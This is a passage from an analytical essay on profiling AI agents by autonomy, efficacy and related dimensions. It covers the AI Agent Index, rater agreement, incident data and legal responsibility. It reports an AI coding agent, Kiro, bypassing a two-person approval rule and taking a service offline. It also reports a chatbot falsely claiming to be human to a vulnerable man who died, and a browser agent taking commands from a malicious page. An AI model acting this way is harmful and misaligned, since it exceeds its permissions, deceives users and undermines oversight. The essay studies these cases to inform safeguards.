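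Even a complete profile would not establish Carlsmith's conclusion, because his argument also depends on how people build and control these systems. It requires that people have strong incentives to build them, that systems which don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do, and that people fail to stop the power-seeking ones. A profile describes a system's traits but not whether its objectives are safe or how well people would respond.

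*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act). The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would keep the intelligence but have no goals of its own and very limited means to act. It would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities. It could also estimate how likely another AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high.

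This proposal resembles Karnofsky's tool AI but is more specific about what to remove. A profile shows what would remain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix would place the system in a mediated environment because people would act on its answers, and its efficacy could still be considerable if governments relied on it. The proposal also depends on intelligence and goal-directedness being separable at a high level. Soares's argument about long tasks casts doubt on that, although a system that only answers questions may not need to carry them out.

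### What the AI Agent Index could find out

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* is the most extensive attempt to document the traits and safeguards of real products. Its researchers selected 30 of 95 candidates, using autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality as entry requirements. They turned some of these into practical checks, requiring, for example, that an agent make at least three tool calls by itself and be able to change things on a computer. They then recorded 45 facts about each agent, as of 31 December 2025.

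Chat assistants mostly operated at levels 1 to 3 on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale of autonomy, and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Business platforms were at levels 1 to 2 while customers designed an agent, but the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5.

These ratings let analysts check whether more autonomous products have stronger safeguards. Four of the 30 products could act autonomously but had no documented way for users to stop them. Perplexity's Comet browser operated at autonomy levels 4 to 5, yet the researchers found no agent-specific safety evaluation or outside testing. Security researchers had already shown that a malicious web page could give Comet commands. The label "AI agent" alone would hide the difference between Comet and ChatGPT Agent, which asks for approval before sensitive steps such as payments.

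The researchers also looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, or 240 entries in all, and found nothing public for 135 of them. They wrote to every company, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A company may test its product without publishing the results, so missing information doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. But a customer needs that information to match safeguards to a profile.

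The index is also a limited test of profiles. It excludes less agentic products, so readers can't use it to compare highly agentic systems with simple ones. It doesn't give each product a graded score for efficacy, goal complexity or generality either.

### Whether raters agree

If two analysts gave the same agent different profiles, they might also choose different safeguards. Wissuchek and Zschech rated four systems by hand for their typology and used OpenAI's Deep Research to rate 43 others. Their study therefore can't show whether human and AI ratings agree, and it reports no agreement figure.

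Deep Research proposed one of the scale's dimensions, normative alignment, which concerns how a system handles ethical and other norms. The researchers acknowledge that they could not check every source Deep Research cited. They also had to estimate some of their own ratings because companies had not published enough about their products.

Studies that rated a single dimension found varying agreement between raters. Two of Wang and colleagues' researchers separately coded 139 incidents as low or high autonomy and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.95. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) used five levels to describe how much work each of 20 people delegated to AI. Two raters chose the same level for only half of the people, though they never differed by more than one level.

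The weighted kappa was still 0.65 because this version of the measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-level difference on a five-level scale counts one-sixteenth as much as a four-level difference. That weighting is reasonable for describing general patterns, but the score is less reassuring if a safeguard applies at level 4 and not at level 3.

More levels don't always lead to poor agreement. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), raters also used five levels to sort developers' written answers by how much AI autonomy the developers would accept. Their agreement was 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two raters. But the answers described people's preferences, and rating a real agent may be harder because its autonomy can vary with the task and settings.

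No published study appears to have had independent raters give complete profiles to the same set of AI systems. For the AI Agent Index, researchers checked one another's entries and found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350, but they were reviewing existing answers, most of them factual. A proper test would hide each rater's scores from the others and report agreement for each dimension.

### Whether profiles predict incidents

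No published study appears to show that profile scores predict incidents. The closest evidence comes from *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which collected 487 public records of agent failures and security weaknesses. In 336 of them, a generative AI system itself took the harmful or potentially harmful action. The table shows how many of these records involved actual harm, grouped by the autonomy the system showed in the event.

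| Autonomy shown | All records | Real attacks and accidents | Weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

The share of records that involve actual harm rises steeply with autonomy, mostly because of where the records came from. Nearly all the records for assistants describe weaknesses that researchers found before anyone was hurt, while more than half of those for fully autonomous systems describe real attacks or accidents. Among real attacks and accidents alone, the share involving actual harm is 86% for assistants and 91% for fully autonomous systems.

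Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for all 487 records as if each autonomy group had the same mix of sources. The adjusted shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. This doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless, because if autonomous systems cause more accidents, part of the difference in sources is an effect of autonomy, and the adjustment removes it.

The registry can't settle the question because nobody knows how many agents of each type were in use. Thirty-two harmful events would be alarming among 1,000 fully autonomous agents but much less so among a million. The researchers assigned autonomy levels after each event, based on what the system had done, so the levels are not predictions.

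Other dimensions are even harder to test. The registry has no information on tool access for any of its 487 records and too little on whether actions were reversible, so researchers can't use it to study efficacy. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that public reports generally leave out the evidence needed to establish causes, and recommends collecting activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools.

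Researchers could profile several hundred agents before release, record how much people used each one, and count the incidents over the following year. They could then check whether the profiles improved on predictions based only on each agent's field and its known hazards.

### When the field matters more

A critic might expect a system's field of use to be a better guide to its risks than a rating of its autonomy. A classroom assistant needs to protect children from harmful material, and a self-driving car needs to avoid pedestrians. Both needs are obvious from the systems' purposes, and a regulator could write rules for both systems without rating their autonomy.

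Some of the worst known harms also involve systems that would score low on most dimensions. Wang and colleagues describe a chatbot that told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address to meet at. He died trying to get there. The chatbot took no action outside the conversation, so its efficacy rating would have been a poor guide to the risk, which depended much more on the man's vulnerability and the chatbot's claim to be human.

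This is a strong objection to using profiles alone, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present them as an addition to rules based on risk or field. A profile is most useful for comparing systems in the same field. Two classroom assistants may have the same pupils and hazards, but if only one can email parents without a teacher's approval, that one needs an extra safeguard.

### Keeping up with new tools and permissions

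A profile can quickly become wrong. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights while fixing a bug. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A profile based on the agent's intended permissions would have underrated its efficacy and autonomy.

Rating every possible version of an agent isn't practical. Ten optional tools allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, even before counting differences in permissions. For platforms on which customers build agents, the AI Agent Index therefore assessed the most capable version a customer could easily set up. This gives a cautious estimate, but it makes many ordinary uses look riskier than they are.

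A company could combine that estimate with a rule like the one for Feng and colleagues' certificates, under which any new tool or access right triggers a new assessment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave open how large a change has to be before an agent needs a new profile. For safety, an agent probably needs one only when the change calls for a different safeguard, as access to the company's bank account would.

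### Who is legally answerable

A profile also can't determine who is responsible when an agent causes harm, because it doesn't specify which type of agency the system has. Fourie classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations.

Fourie calls three of the combinations conventional, three contested and two controversial. A corporation has collective, legal, non-human agency, which is conventional. Individual, legal, non-human agency is controversial, and would include an AI system that could itself be liable or an animal with its own legal standing. Some jurisdictions already grant animals limited standing.

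The law can treat anything as a legal person, meaning a holder of rights or duties, so a higher score does not bring a system closer to legal personhood. A company with no employees can own property and be sued, while a Waymo car rated A.4 cannot. Fourie thinks existing law may be enough when a court can attribute an AI system's actions to its developers or their company, but may not be when the system adopts a goal nobody gave it and its actions are hard to trace to any person's decision.

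A profile could still help a court establish the facts. If the profile recorded that Kiro should not have been able to change live systems without two approvals, the court could ask who gave Kiro that access and why nobody noticed. The court would then have to apply the law to decide whether that person, Amazon or someone else should pay.
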